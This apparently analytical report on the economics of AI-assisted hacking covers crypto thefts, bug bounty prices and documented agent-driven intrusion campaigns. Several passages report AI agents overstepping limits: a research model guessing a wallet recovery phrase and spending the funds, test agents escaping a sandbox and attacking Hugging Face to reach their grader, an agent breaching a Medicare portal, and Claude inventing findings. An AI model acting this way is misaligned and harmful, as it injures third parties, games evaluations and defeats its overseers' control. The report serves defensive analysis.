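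Direct evidence of AI use is scarce, because a theft leaves a transaction on the ledger but no record of who or what wrote it. Natalie Newson of CertiK told Cointelegraph that she instead looks for changes in attackers' behaviour, such as the interest in old contracts. Cointelegraph also reports that Chainalysis identified $36.7 million stolen from projects that had never published their source code. These thefts may also point to AI use, because language models make such code easier to analyse, but skilled people could already analyse it by hand.

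The best-known claim of AI involvement concerns two thefts in April that took almost $600 million. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs thinks the attackers, probably linked to North Korea, used AI to choose targets and design exploits. These are apparently the same two attacks that Hacken attributes mainly to compromised keys and infrastructure. AI may have helped with both, but they are poor examples of an agent finding a flaw in a contract and emptying it.

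OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) attributes a smaller theft, of $4.7 million, to attackers using AI, but the entry is an AI-generated summary with no technical evidence, so it adds little. The clearest documented theft by an AI agent exploited a poorly secured wallet rather than a flawed contract. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI research model that needed funds for a task guessed the wallet's recovery phrase and used the money.

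Public counts of hacks could easily miss the attacks that cheap agents make profitable. PeckShield's monthly figures cover major hacks, and few people would notice a theft like the $1,000 taken from the contract in the live search. Someone would have to search the ledger directly to find such thefts.

### What carries over to other software

Xiao and colleagues argue that the skills used to attack smart contracts apply to all software, since an agent always has to follow a program's logic and test unusual inputs. Results in other software support this. They also show similarly low hit rates and the same dependence on a few large payouts. But several features of smart contracts make them much easier to attack for profit.

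An attacker can copy a smart contract exactly and practise on the copy, because the compiled program is on the ledger even when the source code is unpublished. A company's network is mostly invisible from outside, so an agent has to explore the real one and risk detection. Open-source programs fall in between, because anyone can study the code but not the settings or data on each machine that runs it.

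The exploit also pays the attacker directly, so no victim has to decide whether to pay and the attacker doesn't need a money mule. If the attacker in the live search had kept only 14.4% of the value, like the ransomware gang in the earlier example, GPT-5's two exploits would have brought in $532 and the attacker would have lost $2,944. Even with no costs per success, breaking even would have required flaws worth about $12,100 on average.

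Collecting the proceeds of a smart contract attack also has some cost. White's *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* describes a thief who created about 10 quadrillion of a gaming project's tokens. Selling them crashed the price, and only about $1.87 million reached Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. V is therefore what buyers will pay during the theft, which may be a tiny fraction of the tokens' listed value.

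Some victims negotiate, but only after the thief has the money. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that Hydration, a lending network, paused its system after losing $2.23 million and offered the thief 10% to return the rest. A thief would accept only if laundering and the risk of arrest would cost more than 90% of the stolen money. After a $12 million theft from Chainflip, the thief immediately exchanged the tokens for a currency that no issuer could freeze and sent it through Tornado Cash, White writes in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*.

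Patching also works differently, because many contracts can't be changed after their release. Only 153 of the 541 in CyberChainBench were designed to allow updates. Tornado Cash is one of the contracts that can't be changed. In December 2026, when it held about $491 million, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that the cryptography behind it was no longer safe. According to White, in *Assume it's cooked*, the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money. The money in a contract like this stays exposed until its owners withdraw it or a thief takes it, however quickly the developers respond.

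The money in a smart contract can usually be stolen only once, and the first thief may take all of it. An exploit for a file-sharing program, by contrast, may work on thousands of servers, so an attacker who arrives late can still find some that nobody has attacked. Competition therefore reduces profits faster in smart contracts than in most other software. Slow payment and uncertain collection matter much more in attacks on other software.

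## Bug bounties and exploit prices as evidence of what flaws are worth

Thefts from smart contracts leave a public record of what attackers earned from a flaw. For other software, some of the best evidence is what people pay for flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the software's owner for a bug bounty, sell a working exploit to a broker, or use it in an attack. Only the income from an attack counts as V in the break-even formula, but criminals mostly keep that income secret, while owners publish their bounties and some brokers publish price lists.

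### Why one flaw has three prices

Google pays up to $250,000 for a full-chain Chrome exploit, which lets an attacker take control of a computer through a web page. It pays another $250,000 if the exploit also defeats MiraclePtr, one of the browser's protections, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026). Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 price list from the broker Crowdfense, which offered up to $3 million for Chrome exploits, up to $5 million for Android and $5 million to $7 million for the iPhone. Google's maximum rewards of $250,000 and $500,000 are 8% and 17% of Crowdfense's top price for Chrome.

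Brokers pay more than bounty programs, partly for exclusivity. Their customers, many of them governments, want to use an exploit for as long as possible, and once someone reports the flaw to Google, the exploit stops working on every machine that installs the patch. Brokers also expect a finished exploit that works reliably and escapes detection, while most bounties require only proof that the flaw exists. An attacker who uses the exploit may earn more than a broker would pay, but risks prison and has to collect the money and then launder it, which isn't necessary with a bounty.

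Neither bug bounties nor published exploit prices measure what a criminal could earn from a flaw. A government may pay millions for an exploit for a phone that holds nothing worth stealing. A software owner has little reason to pay a bounty larger than what it would cost to find the flaw without help. If AI cuts that cost from $5,000 to $500, the bounty can fall to $500 even though the flaw is just as dangerous. A falling bounty therefore doesn't show that attacks have become less profitable.

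Broker prices could fall if AI shortens the time a zero-day stays secret. RAND's 2017 study put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years, so a buyer who pays $3 million for one pays about $435,000 per year of use. If AI-assisted searches cut the average life to one year, the same buyer should pay only $435,000, less than twice Google's bounty. Crowdfense's list is too old to show whether prices have begun to fall for this reason.

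### How Google's prices changed in 2026

Google paid just under $12 million in bounties in 2024 (Google, 2025) and $17.1 million in 2025. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that the 2025 total was more than double that of four years earlier. In 2024, Google paid $3.4 million of its bounties for 337 valid Chrome reports, an average of about $10,100 each.

In spring 2026, Google raised its highest Android rewards and cut most of its Chrome rewards. In November, it introduced a $250,000 reward for flaws that give full administrative control of its cloud systems (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*).

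| Google's reward for | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip, with no action by the user | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| The same without lasting control | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Full-chain Chrome exploit | $250,000 (2024) | $250,000 |
| Most serious cloud flaw | $151,515 (2024) | $250,000 |
| Chrome memory flaw, base rate | $500 (spring 2026) | $2,000 (October 2026) |

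Paganini quotes Google as saying that AI has made it effortless to write long, detailed reports. Google dropped bonuses it had introduced in 2025 for some serious Chrome flaws, citing the number of AI-generated reports. It still expected its total payouts to rise in 2026.

The $500 base rate lasted less than six months. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new focus on complex memory flaws. Google now pays up to $20,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker control what Chrome writes to memory, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). Prices have risen for attacks that are still difficult, while prices for more routine flaws fell and then partly recovered. Google may have cut rewards for routine flaws too far to keep skilled researchers interested.

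Exploits built with AI can also earn the highest rewards. In October, Google paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a full-chain Chrome exploit that its researchers had built in six days with an OpenAI model. Cubbins (2026) calls this a record in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, but Computing reports a $605,000 payment for an Android flaw in 2022. XBOW's profit was less than $250,000 because it had to pay for its staff, the model and any failed searches.

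### What AI agents could have earned in 2025

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared agents' token costs with the bounties they would have earned. They rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which owners had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. In the detection task, an agent had to find a flaw without being told what to look for and write an exploit that worked on the flawed version but failed on a patched one.

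| Agent | Flaws found | Bounties | Token cost | Bounties per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | $34 |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | $30 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 1 | $1,080 | $66 | $16 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | $7 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 2 | $1,025 | $203 | $5 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 | $1 |
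| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | $44 | $0 |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0 | $0 | $368 | $0 |

The software around the model strongly affected the results. OpenAI's o3-high found five flaws for $123 when run through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, but none for $368 when run through the researchers' agent.

These returns look excellent mainly because every system contained a flaw that someone had paid for. Codex with o3-high earned about 30 times its token cost, so it would break even if one target in 30 had such a flaw. If only one in 1,000 did, each flaw would cost about $24,600 to find and bring in an average of $744. A bounty hunter also has to be the first to report a flaw, because owners rarely pay for the same one twice.

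Zhang and colleagues found that telling the agents which type of weakness to look for raised their total earnings from $9,700 to $18,705. They suggest that an agent could try each type in turn, since fewer than 1,000 exist. But searching separately for each of the 27 types in the benchmark would raise the token bill for all eight agents from $1,174 to about $31,700, if every search cost the same. The searches would then lose about $13,000. They would be profitable only if the agent could first narrow the list to about 15 likely types.

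Agents did much better once they knew about a flaw. They wrote working exploits for 32.5% to 67.5% of the flaws when given a full report. Codex with o4-mini patched 36 of the 40 flaws for $21, or 58 cents per patch.

The detection results are out of date. In them, all eight agents together would have earned $9,700, less than half the $20,000 that a single flaw in Chrome's V8 earned during the *SEC-bench Pro* tests in 2026. Newer models find more flaws, but their operators compete with everyone else who has the same models.

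### What older studies of bounties imply

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190. The cost of both programmes compared well with that of hiring full-time researchers. Google paid an average of about $1,160 per Chrome flaw, and by 2024 that figure had risen almost ninefold. Chrome probably had fewer easy flaws left by then, although Google had also begun to reward more elaborate exploits.

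A researcher's expected return from a bug bounty programme falls as they find more flaws in it. Maillart and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied programmes on HackerOne and found that the chance of discovering another flaw fell faster than the rewards rose. Researchers therefore had good reason to move to newly opened programmes, where no one had yet found the easy flaws.

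Raising bounties brings in few extra reports. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated that a 1% rise in bounties increases the number of valid reports by only 0.1% to 0.2%. If that holds for large changes, doubling the bounty would bring in 7% to 15% more reports. An owner who used to receive 100 valid reports at $1,000 each would now pay $2,000 for every report, so each additional one would cost about $8,700 to $16,000. Sridhar and Ng concluded that many researchers also care about things other than money, such as reputation or the chance to learn.

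These estimates describe people with limited time, and agents will probably respond to prices differently. Few people would spend a week looking for a $100 flaw, but an operator whose agent finds one for $25 will sell it for $100. Owners should therefore be able to buy routine flaws cheaply, as Google tried to do with Chrome. Agents can also search a new bounty programme within days, so its owner may receive reports of most of the easy flaws at once, followed by many duplicates.

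### The defender's break-even point

In the race model of Gervais and Zhou, the defender wins half the time, like the attacker, but receives only a bounty worth a fraction b of the flaw's value, V. The defender's expected profit per contract is

ρ · b · V / 2 − c

Setting this to zero gives

V* = 2c / (b · ρ)

With c at $3, ρ at 0.1% and b at 10%, the defender breaks even at $60,000, ten times the attacker's $6,000. The attacker can also search more afterwards, because exploiting a $100,000 flaw brings in enough to pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a defender's $10,000 bounty for the same flaw covers only 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that defenders can keep up only if bounties approach the full value of a flaw or defence becomes ten times cheaper.

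The defender in this model is a bounty hunter. Owners who scan their own code avoid the whole loss, so b equals 1 and the tenfold gap disappears. If they also scan before release, when no attacker is racing them, the factor of 2 disappears too. Their break-even value is then c/ρ, or $3,000, half of the attacker's.

This assumes that an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. If the chance of that is a, an owner who scans before release breaks even at

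V* = c / (ρ · a)

| Who scans | Expected gain from a flaw | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, racing a defender | Half of V | $6,000 |
| Bounty hunter, racing an attacker | 5% of V | $60,000 |
| Owner after release, racing an attacker | Half of V | $6,000 |
| Owner before release, attack certain | All of V | $3,000 |
| Owner before release, 5% chance of attack | 5% of V | $60,000 |

The value of *a* may be close to 1 for a smart contract that holds a lot of money, but it is probably much lower for most other software, since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws. On the other hand, if the victim loses eight times *V*, as in the earlier comparison of ransomware payments and recovery costs, the $60,000 in the last row falls to $7,500.

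Gervais and Zhou also leave out the human work of checking reports, and an owner has to fix whatever the scan finds. If this work costs f per real flaw, the owner's break-even value becomes

V* = (f + c / ρ) / a

If f is $1,000 and an attack is certain, the result is $4,000. The formula resembles the attacker's, but f replaces the attacker's cost per success, k, and a replaces the share of the money the attacker keeps, m. Cheaper scans therefore can't lower the owner's break-even value below f/a.

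The tenfold gap returns when the people who could scan the code bear little of the loss. A software company whose customers suffer 90% of the damage avoids only the other 10% by scanning, so its b is 10%, the same as the bounty hunter's. Volunteers who maintain a free library may lose nothing when an attacker uses it to break into a bank. An abandoned contract has no owner to scan it or pay a bounty, so b is zero and honest scanning is unprofitable however much the flaw is worth.

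Owners of important software already scan it for flaws themselves. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses its Gemini models to find, sort and patch flaws. Owners probably have the greatest advantage in programs like Chrome, while attackers keep an advantage in the many less widely used programs, where few owners have the money or incentive to search.

### Why reviewing and fixing are now the bottleneck

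Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made suspected flaws cheap while leaving the work of reviewing, fixing and releasing software expensive. They extend their cost formula to cover everything needed for an accepted fix:

cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N · π)

As before, C_G and C_V are the costs of generating and checking N reports, a share π of which are real. C_R is the cost of preparing patches and tests. C_T is the cost of the maintainers' work, such as setting priorities and reviewing and releasing patches.

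Suppose a search costs $40 in tokens per real flaw and produces five reports for each real flaw, about the ratio in Anthropic's work with Mozilla. At $100 an hour, spending an hour checking each of the five reports costs $500, and six hours of patching and review cost $600. Each fix then costs $1,140. A free model would reduce this by only 3.5%, while halving the human work would reduce it by 48%.

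The BountyBench results show that agents can already write many patches for less than a dollar each, so writing the code isn't the main obstacle. But a patch can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover. Someone who knows the program has to check each patch, so the time needed grows in proportion to the number of patches. Pesoli and colleagues therefore propose measuring success by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. They also want companies that search other people's software to check their findings and write the patches before reporting anything.

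Pesoli and colleagues predicted that bounty programmes would pay less for bare suspicions and more for reports with reproducible evidence, tests and suggested patches. Google's Android programme has changed in line with this prediction and now strongly encourages reports that include a fix. For Chrome, though, Paganini quotes Google asking for concise reports with only a way to reproduce the flaw and the files needed to check it, because Google's own tools can explain the flaw and suggest a fix. Software owners with good AI tools may therefore need less from outsiders than Pesoli and colleagues expected. Volunteer projects are less likely to have such tools or the staff to run them.

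### Programmes overwhelmed by reports

Bounties make the review problem worse because the sender of a report doesn't pay for its review. Suppose a bounty is $500, a report costs its sender $1 to generate, and the owner spends $30 reviewing it. The sender profits if more than one report in 500 is valid. At that rate, the owner spends $15,000 on reviews for each flaw found, plus the $500 bounty. If senders lost a $20 deposit on every invalid report, they would need about one valid report in 25 to break even, and reviews would cost the owner about $750 per flaw. Requiring every report to include a test that a program can run would also spare the owner much of the review.

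Several programmes closed or restricted submissions in 2026.

| When | Programme | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | curl | Ended payments and moved reports to GitHub |
| March | Google's open-source programme | Required stronger proof |
| April | Nextcloud | Ended its paid programme |
| By early May | Internet Bug Bounty | Paused new submissions |
| July | GitHub | Split its programme into a public and a private part |
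| October | Google's open-source programme | Stopped accepting most new reports |

curl's developers ended their bounties because of fake and AI-generated reports, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, gave a similar reason in a message to researchers, which appears in ph00lt0 (2026), in *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*. GitHub's new structure followed a flood of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, explains.

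To filter reports, Google tightened its rules in March. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes the change as a ban on AI-generated reports, but in the statement it quotes, Google only demands better proof. On 1 October, Google suspended most of its open-source bug bounty programme, which had paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw, because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated reports were invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, says that Google still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which concern how software is built and distributed, and plans to announce a new format in early 2027.

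A rise in reports could overwhelm a bounty programme with a fixed number of reviewers even if the quality of reports never fell. The Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026) gives figures from a bounty company, apparently HackerOne, whose submissions rose by 76% in the year to March while the share of valid reports stayed at 25%. Owners therefore had 76% more real flaws to fix. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that better AI-assisted reports had begun to arrive in recent weeks.

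### Bounties as an alternative to crime

Someone with a cheap flaw-finder can sell its findings legally. If p is the chance that the owner pays, B is the bounty and A is the expected cost of arrest, reporting a flaw is more profitable than using it when

p · B > m · V − k − A

Suppose a flaw in a smart contract would let a thief keep $90,000 after laundering, and the owner reliably pays a $10,000 bounty. Someone who cares only about money will report the flaw only if the expected loss from arrest exceeds $80,000, as it would with a 10% chance of losing more than $800,000. If another flaw would earn an attacker $2,500 after costs and the owner offers $2,000, the expected loss only has to exceed $500. If the owner pays only half the time because of duplicate reports and disputes, it has to exceed $1,500.

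Bounties can therefore compete with crime for flaws that earn attackers little, but owners of small software programs seldom offer them. Suppose an agent finds 100 flaws in such programs, and five qualify for a $1,000 bounty. Reporting those five earns $5,000, while exploiting all 100 at a profit of $500 each earns $50,000, so crime pays better if the expected cost of arrest is low. When bounty schemes for widely used free software close, even fewer legal buyers remain.

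Most people also earn far less from bounties than the top rewards. Sophos' *bug bounties in the mythos era* reports that in 2025 the company offered up to $80,000 per flaw but paid $59,400 for about 52 reports, or about $1,140 each. Around 420 researchers took part, so the average participant earned about $141. A large payment like XBOW's may attract people to legal bug hunting, but few will earn as much, and payment can take months.

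Raising bounties may not change many people's choices. Sridhar and Ng's estimates suggest that honest researchers respond only weakly to money, so cutting rewards probably wouldn't turn many of them into criminals. The estimates are weak evidence about people who already attack for profit, because they don't appear in bounty data. A would-be attacker could also do both, reporting ordinary flaws to pay for the search and using or selling the few that are worth much more than their bounties.

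## Attacks carried out with AI agents so far

Attackers had begun using AI agents against real organisations by late 2025, and over the next year investigators documented more than a dozen such campaigns. Most of the attackers wanted money. The published figures for three of the campaigns are detailed enough to estimate what a successful break-in cost.

### How much the agents did alone

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The group got into only a small number of its targets. If that means two to four, the success rate was 7% to 13%. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the spies had to check its results.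 A spy agency may accept the low success rate and the extra checking, since it picks targets for their secrets and doesn't need to recover its costs.

Amazon reported in early 2026 that an attacker seeking money had used AI to help break into over 600 Fortinet firewalls in 55 countries in about five weeks, or about 17 a day. The attacker took easy targets, firewalls with weak or reused passwords and no second login step. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of firewalls the attacker tried.

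Agents sometimes fail at the break-in itself. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described an operator who sent orders over Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek. The agent found targets, looked for exploits and started attacks without help. Forkast reports that the campaign had over 460 targets and that many of the autonomous attempts failed because the exploits needed particular settings on the target. Unit 42 confirmed only break-ins that the operator did by hand. The spies in Anthropic's report had done something similar months earlier, although Forkast calls this campaign the first documented use of AI for autonomous attacks outside a test.

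Even attackers in the same region can use AI very differently. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that the security company TrendAI reconstructed from exposed servers. In one, the open-source tool CyberStrikeAI divided the whole job among 44 agents. They tested the defences of at least 19 organisations, but it is unclear how many they broke into. In another, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and build tools. In the third, an experienced attacker used AI only to write tools and scripts.

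The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes affiliates, the gang members who carry out break-ins, who targeted an estimated 62 organisations with AI tools that worked with human approval. Approval probably costs such a gang little. If an intrusion needs 20 approvals of a minute each, they add $20 at $60 an hour, while one mistake in a large company's network could lose the gang a ransom worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

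### Online shops and payment companies

Some of the best evidence on costs comes from a server that investigators at the security company Gambit recovered from an attacker. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the attacker's campaign against online shops. The attacker used one open-source tool to search for flaws, a second, Cairn, to break in, and a third to manage the campaign. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the attacker launched 105 attacks and got into at least 27 companies. If each attack had a different target, the success rate was at least 26%. The attacker had deleted the records of 57 attacks, so the true rate may be higher.

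According to the operator's accounts, scans cost $25.46 on average and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. The $25 in Sela's title is therefore the cost per company attacked. Since 26% of the attacks succeeded, the cost per company breached was about $99. This figure may be too low, because a scan may not cover the whole attack. Sela estimates that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on models in about seven weeks. Dividing that by the 27 known victims gives $440 to $670 each, which is too high because the operator also broke into at least tens of other companies in that time.

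The campaign also required some human work. The operator typed 1,951 short instructions into the managing tool. If each took two minutes, including reading the agent's results, the total was 65 hours, which would cost $3,900 at $60 an hour. That is between a fifth and a third of the model bill.

The operator stole at least 600,000 unexpired card numbers and placed card-stealing code on the websites of five companies. The operator would need to earn three cents per card to recover $18,000. All the card numbers came from two companies, so this campaign, like the smart contract searches, depended on a few large hauls. In at least one case, the agent destroyed a victim's data while removing traces of the attack, which harmed the victim but earned the operator nothing.

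Sela's report prompted another researcher, Snorre Fagerland, to look for control panels that attackers had left open. His *Inside Cairn* (2026) describes more than 20 Cairn panels that were probably malicious and links 14 of them to a single Chinese-language group. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker, apparently from this group, tried more than 1,200 websites from 25 September to mid-October and broke into the sites of more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost roughly $5,000, or about $4 per site tried and $50 per success. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

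Successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours. Paying a person $60 an hour for that time would cost $1,380, although an expert might need far less time.

Many of these break-ins may be worth little. The farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters it had no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information. Snorre Fagerland thinks the group is collecting lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from them later.

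In November, another operator looked for companies that hold card numbers for many shops. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company SOCRadar. The operator first screened 188 online merchants to identify their payment companies, then ran agents against 26 payment and affiliate companies. Three of the 26 lost a total of 737,793 card numbers, of which 400,250 had not expired. Faisal's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (2026) reports that 24 of the 28 runs cost $75.77, or $3.16 each. At that price, all 28 would have cost about $88, or about $29 for each company that lost card numbers.

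The runs were very long but cheap. The agents used 7.44 billion tokens, about 266 million per run, at about 1.2 cents per million. That price matches AISI's figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the operator did use DeepSeek models. At AISI's price for Opus 4.6, each run would have cost about $226. The $29 bill covers only the searches, and SOCRadar thinks separate Cairn agents carried out the thefts. The bill also leaves out the operator's servers and the 3,537 proxies that hid where the traffic came from.

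| Targets | Tried | Breached | Hit rate | Model cost per attempt | Model cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops (Sela) | 105 | At least 27 | At least 26% | About $25 | About $99 |
| Company websites (Claims Journal) | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | About 8% | About $4 | About $50 |
| Payment companies (ThreatRoundup, Faisal) | 26 | 3 lost card numbers | 12% | About $3 | About $29 |

These hit rates are roughly 80 to 260 times the 0.1% in the earlier examples. An agent that attacks a company can use any flaw in any of its systems, and may keep trying for a day. The operators also chose their targets. One set of instructions that Fagerland translates covers shopping sites with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, where software had already confirmed that a visitor could place an order. This operator was skipping the smallest shops, which have few cards to steal.

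At $50 per break-in, the cost of the model hardly affects whether an attack is profitable. If turning each success into money costs $2,000 and the attacker keeps half the value, as in the earlier example, the break-even value is $4,100, compared with $4,000 if the models were free. Investigators can count stolen cards but rarely see what a thief earns from them, and SOCRadar had not seen the 737,793 stolen cards it reported for sale.

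Stolen AI access may be easier to profit from, because someone who runs agents can use the computing capacity directly, without a buyer or a launderer. The attacker in TrendAI's human-led case also went after AI services to get computing capacity cheaply. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform. The intruders got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

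### Known flaws, weak passwords and new flaws

Attackers often use agents to exploit flaws that are already public. *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a suspected Russian-speaking attacker used hundreds of agents to compromise at least 440 installations of PaperCut, a print-management program. Because the cost of an exploit was spread over so many installations, most of the spending probably went to reaching the machines and to the agents' work inside them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a framework that exploited patched flaws with no human input.

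Exploiting weak passwords can cost even less, as it did for the firewall attacker in Amazon's report. In TrendAI's human-led case, the attacker stole land records and email data from a server that still had its factory-set password. But guessing passwords can fail even on a large scale. The attacker in SOCRadar's case generated about 130 million login combinations, and the surviving logs contain no successful login.

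The agents that attacked shops often had to find new flaws, because a shop's website may run code that no other site uses. TrendAI still describes the work of AI attackers as "looking for unlocked doors", since the kinds of weakness haven't changed. Fagerland, who was more impressed, told Reuters that when agents found no way into a large company's main application, they located a related control panel and spent hours turning a subtle flaw in it into a break-in. A human attacker could have done the same, but would probably not have spent that long on one of 1,200 targets.

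Exploits for unknown flaws in widely used software are rarer in these reports. Google has reported finding an AI-built zero-day exploit before criminals could use it in a planned mass attack.

Agents can move quickly once inside a network. Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to an attack on an internet provider in which the intruder compromised three servers within 13 minutes and reached subscriber records, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A security team that takes an hour to answer an alarm would have been too late to protect the servers. In another attack for profit, agents collected thousands of login details in under six hours, as The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports.

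Boykey Sidley (2026) argues in *The economics of hacking no longer favour security systems* that one operator can now direct swarms of agents to break into neglected devices worldwide and hold them to ransom. The Fortinet and PaperCut campaigns support the claim about break-ins. Collecting hundreds of ransoms is harder, as the Cl0p gang found when most victims of its mass data thefts refused to pay.

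### Attacks with no profit motive

Agents have also attacked outside systems while working on tasks unrelated to the victim. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym when some of them escaped the test environment and reached the internet. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that the agents had improvised, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of runs, so the attackers were at most a few percent of the total. But of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack started, more than 90% took part.

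By then the agents on the board could produce the right answer to any task. They expected the grader to check whether they had solved the task as intended, and most of those that joined at the peak of the attack did so to get information about the grader or access to it. The published benchmark includes such a check, but OpenAI's internal version did not, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

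Graber models the decision to attack with a threshold that resembles a break-even point but contains no money. An agent attacks only if its confidence that the grader checks its methods is higher than

η / (η + ψ + εaM̄)

Here η is the danger the agent sees in attacking, ψ is how far one attacker could alter the record that the grader sees, and εaM̄ is how far the whole group could alter it. If η is 1 and the other two terms add up to 4, an agent attacks only if it is at least 20% confident. The model covers the hundreds of agents that joined in, but it can't explain the discoveries that made the attack possible, which came from a dozen or so leading agents. The model leaves out the price of tokens because OpenAI paid for the runs.

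Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from Information Age, reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

### Whether AI attacks have become more common

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common, mainly because models had become better at coding and could now use other software to complete tasks. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois said that agents had fundamentally changed the economics of exploitation, but his example was the same $50 campaign that Fagerland had found.

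Most of the published cases came to light after June 2026, which fits Ji's view, but researchers were also looking harder by then. Fagerland searched for open panels because of Sela's report and found more than 20 malicious ones within days. Some reports may also describe the same people, since the attackers in both Sela's and Fagerland's reports wrote in Chinese, used Cairn and targeted online shops.

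Attack tools are spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed consoles for ARTEX, an AI tool that attackers have used against organisations in South Korea and Japan. About 90% first appeared after the tool was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a person with five servers may be counted five times. Some users may be testing their own systems, as Fagerland found with Cairn.

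General statistics on attacks show less change. In Garrity's data, the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 in the first half of 2026. But a campaign that breaks into 440 PaperCut installations through a few flaws adds only those flaws to the count, and a flaw in one shop's own code usually doesn't appear in a public database. The count also ends in June, before most of the campaigns described here.

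The record number of ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence too. The count was already rising fast in 2025, when few gangs are known to have used agents, and it leaves out thieves who steal cards without demanding a ransom.

### Why victims rarely know that an agent attacked them

A victim sees login attempts and requests to its servers, which look much the same whether a person, a script or an agent sends them. Speed and persistence are only hints that an agent is involved. OpenCode's founder said an attacker had been trying to get in for 48 hours without a break, but an ordinary script can do that too. To show that an agent chose each step, investigators usually need the attacker's own records.

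Researchers often get these records only because an attacker has left a server open. Gambit, NorForge (Fagerland's company), SOCRadar and TrendAI all worked from exposed or recovered servers or panels. Estimating the total number of attackers from such finds requires guessing what share of them leave a server or panel open. Five exposed groups would imply 50 in total if one in ten does, but only ten if half do.

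Careless attackers may also differ from careful ones. Fagerland found no obvious sign of state-sponsored activity on the open panels, but he assumes that states know how to secure theirs. The true share of espionage is therefore probably higher than these cases suggest. The hit rates are also uncertain because agents may overreport their successes. Sela's team verified many of the break-ins through stolen data and live websites, but relied on the agents' logs and reports for others.

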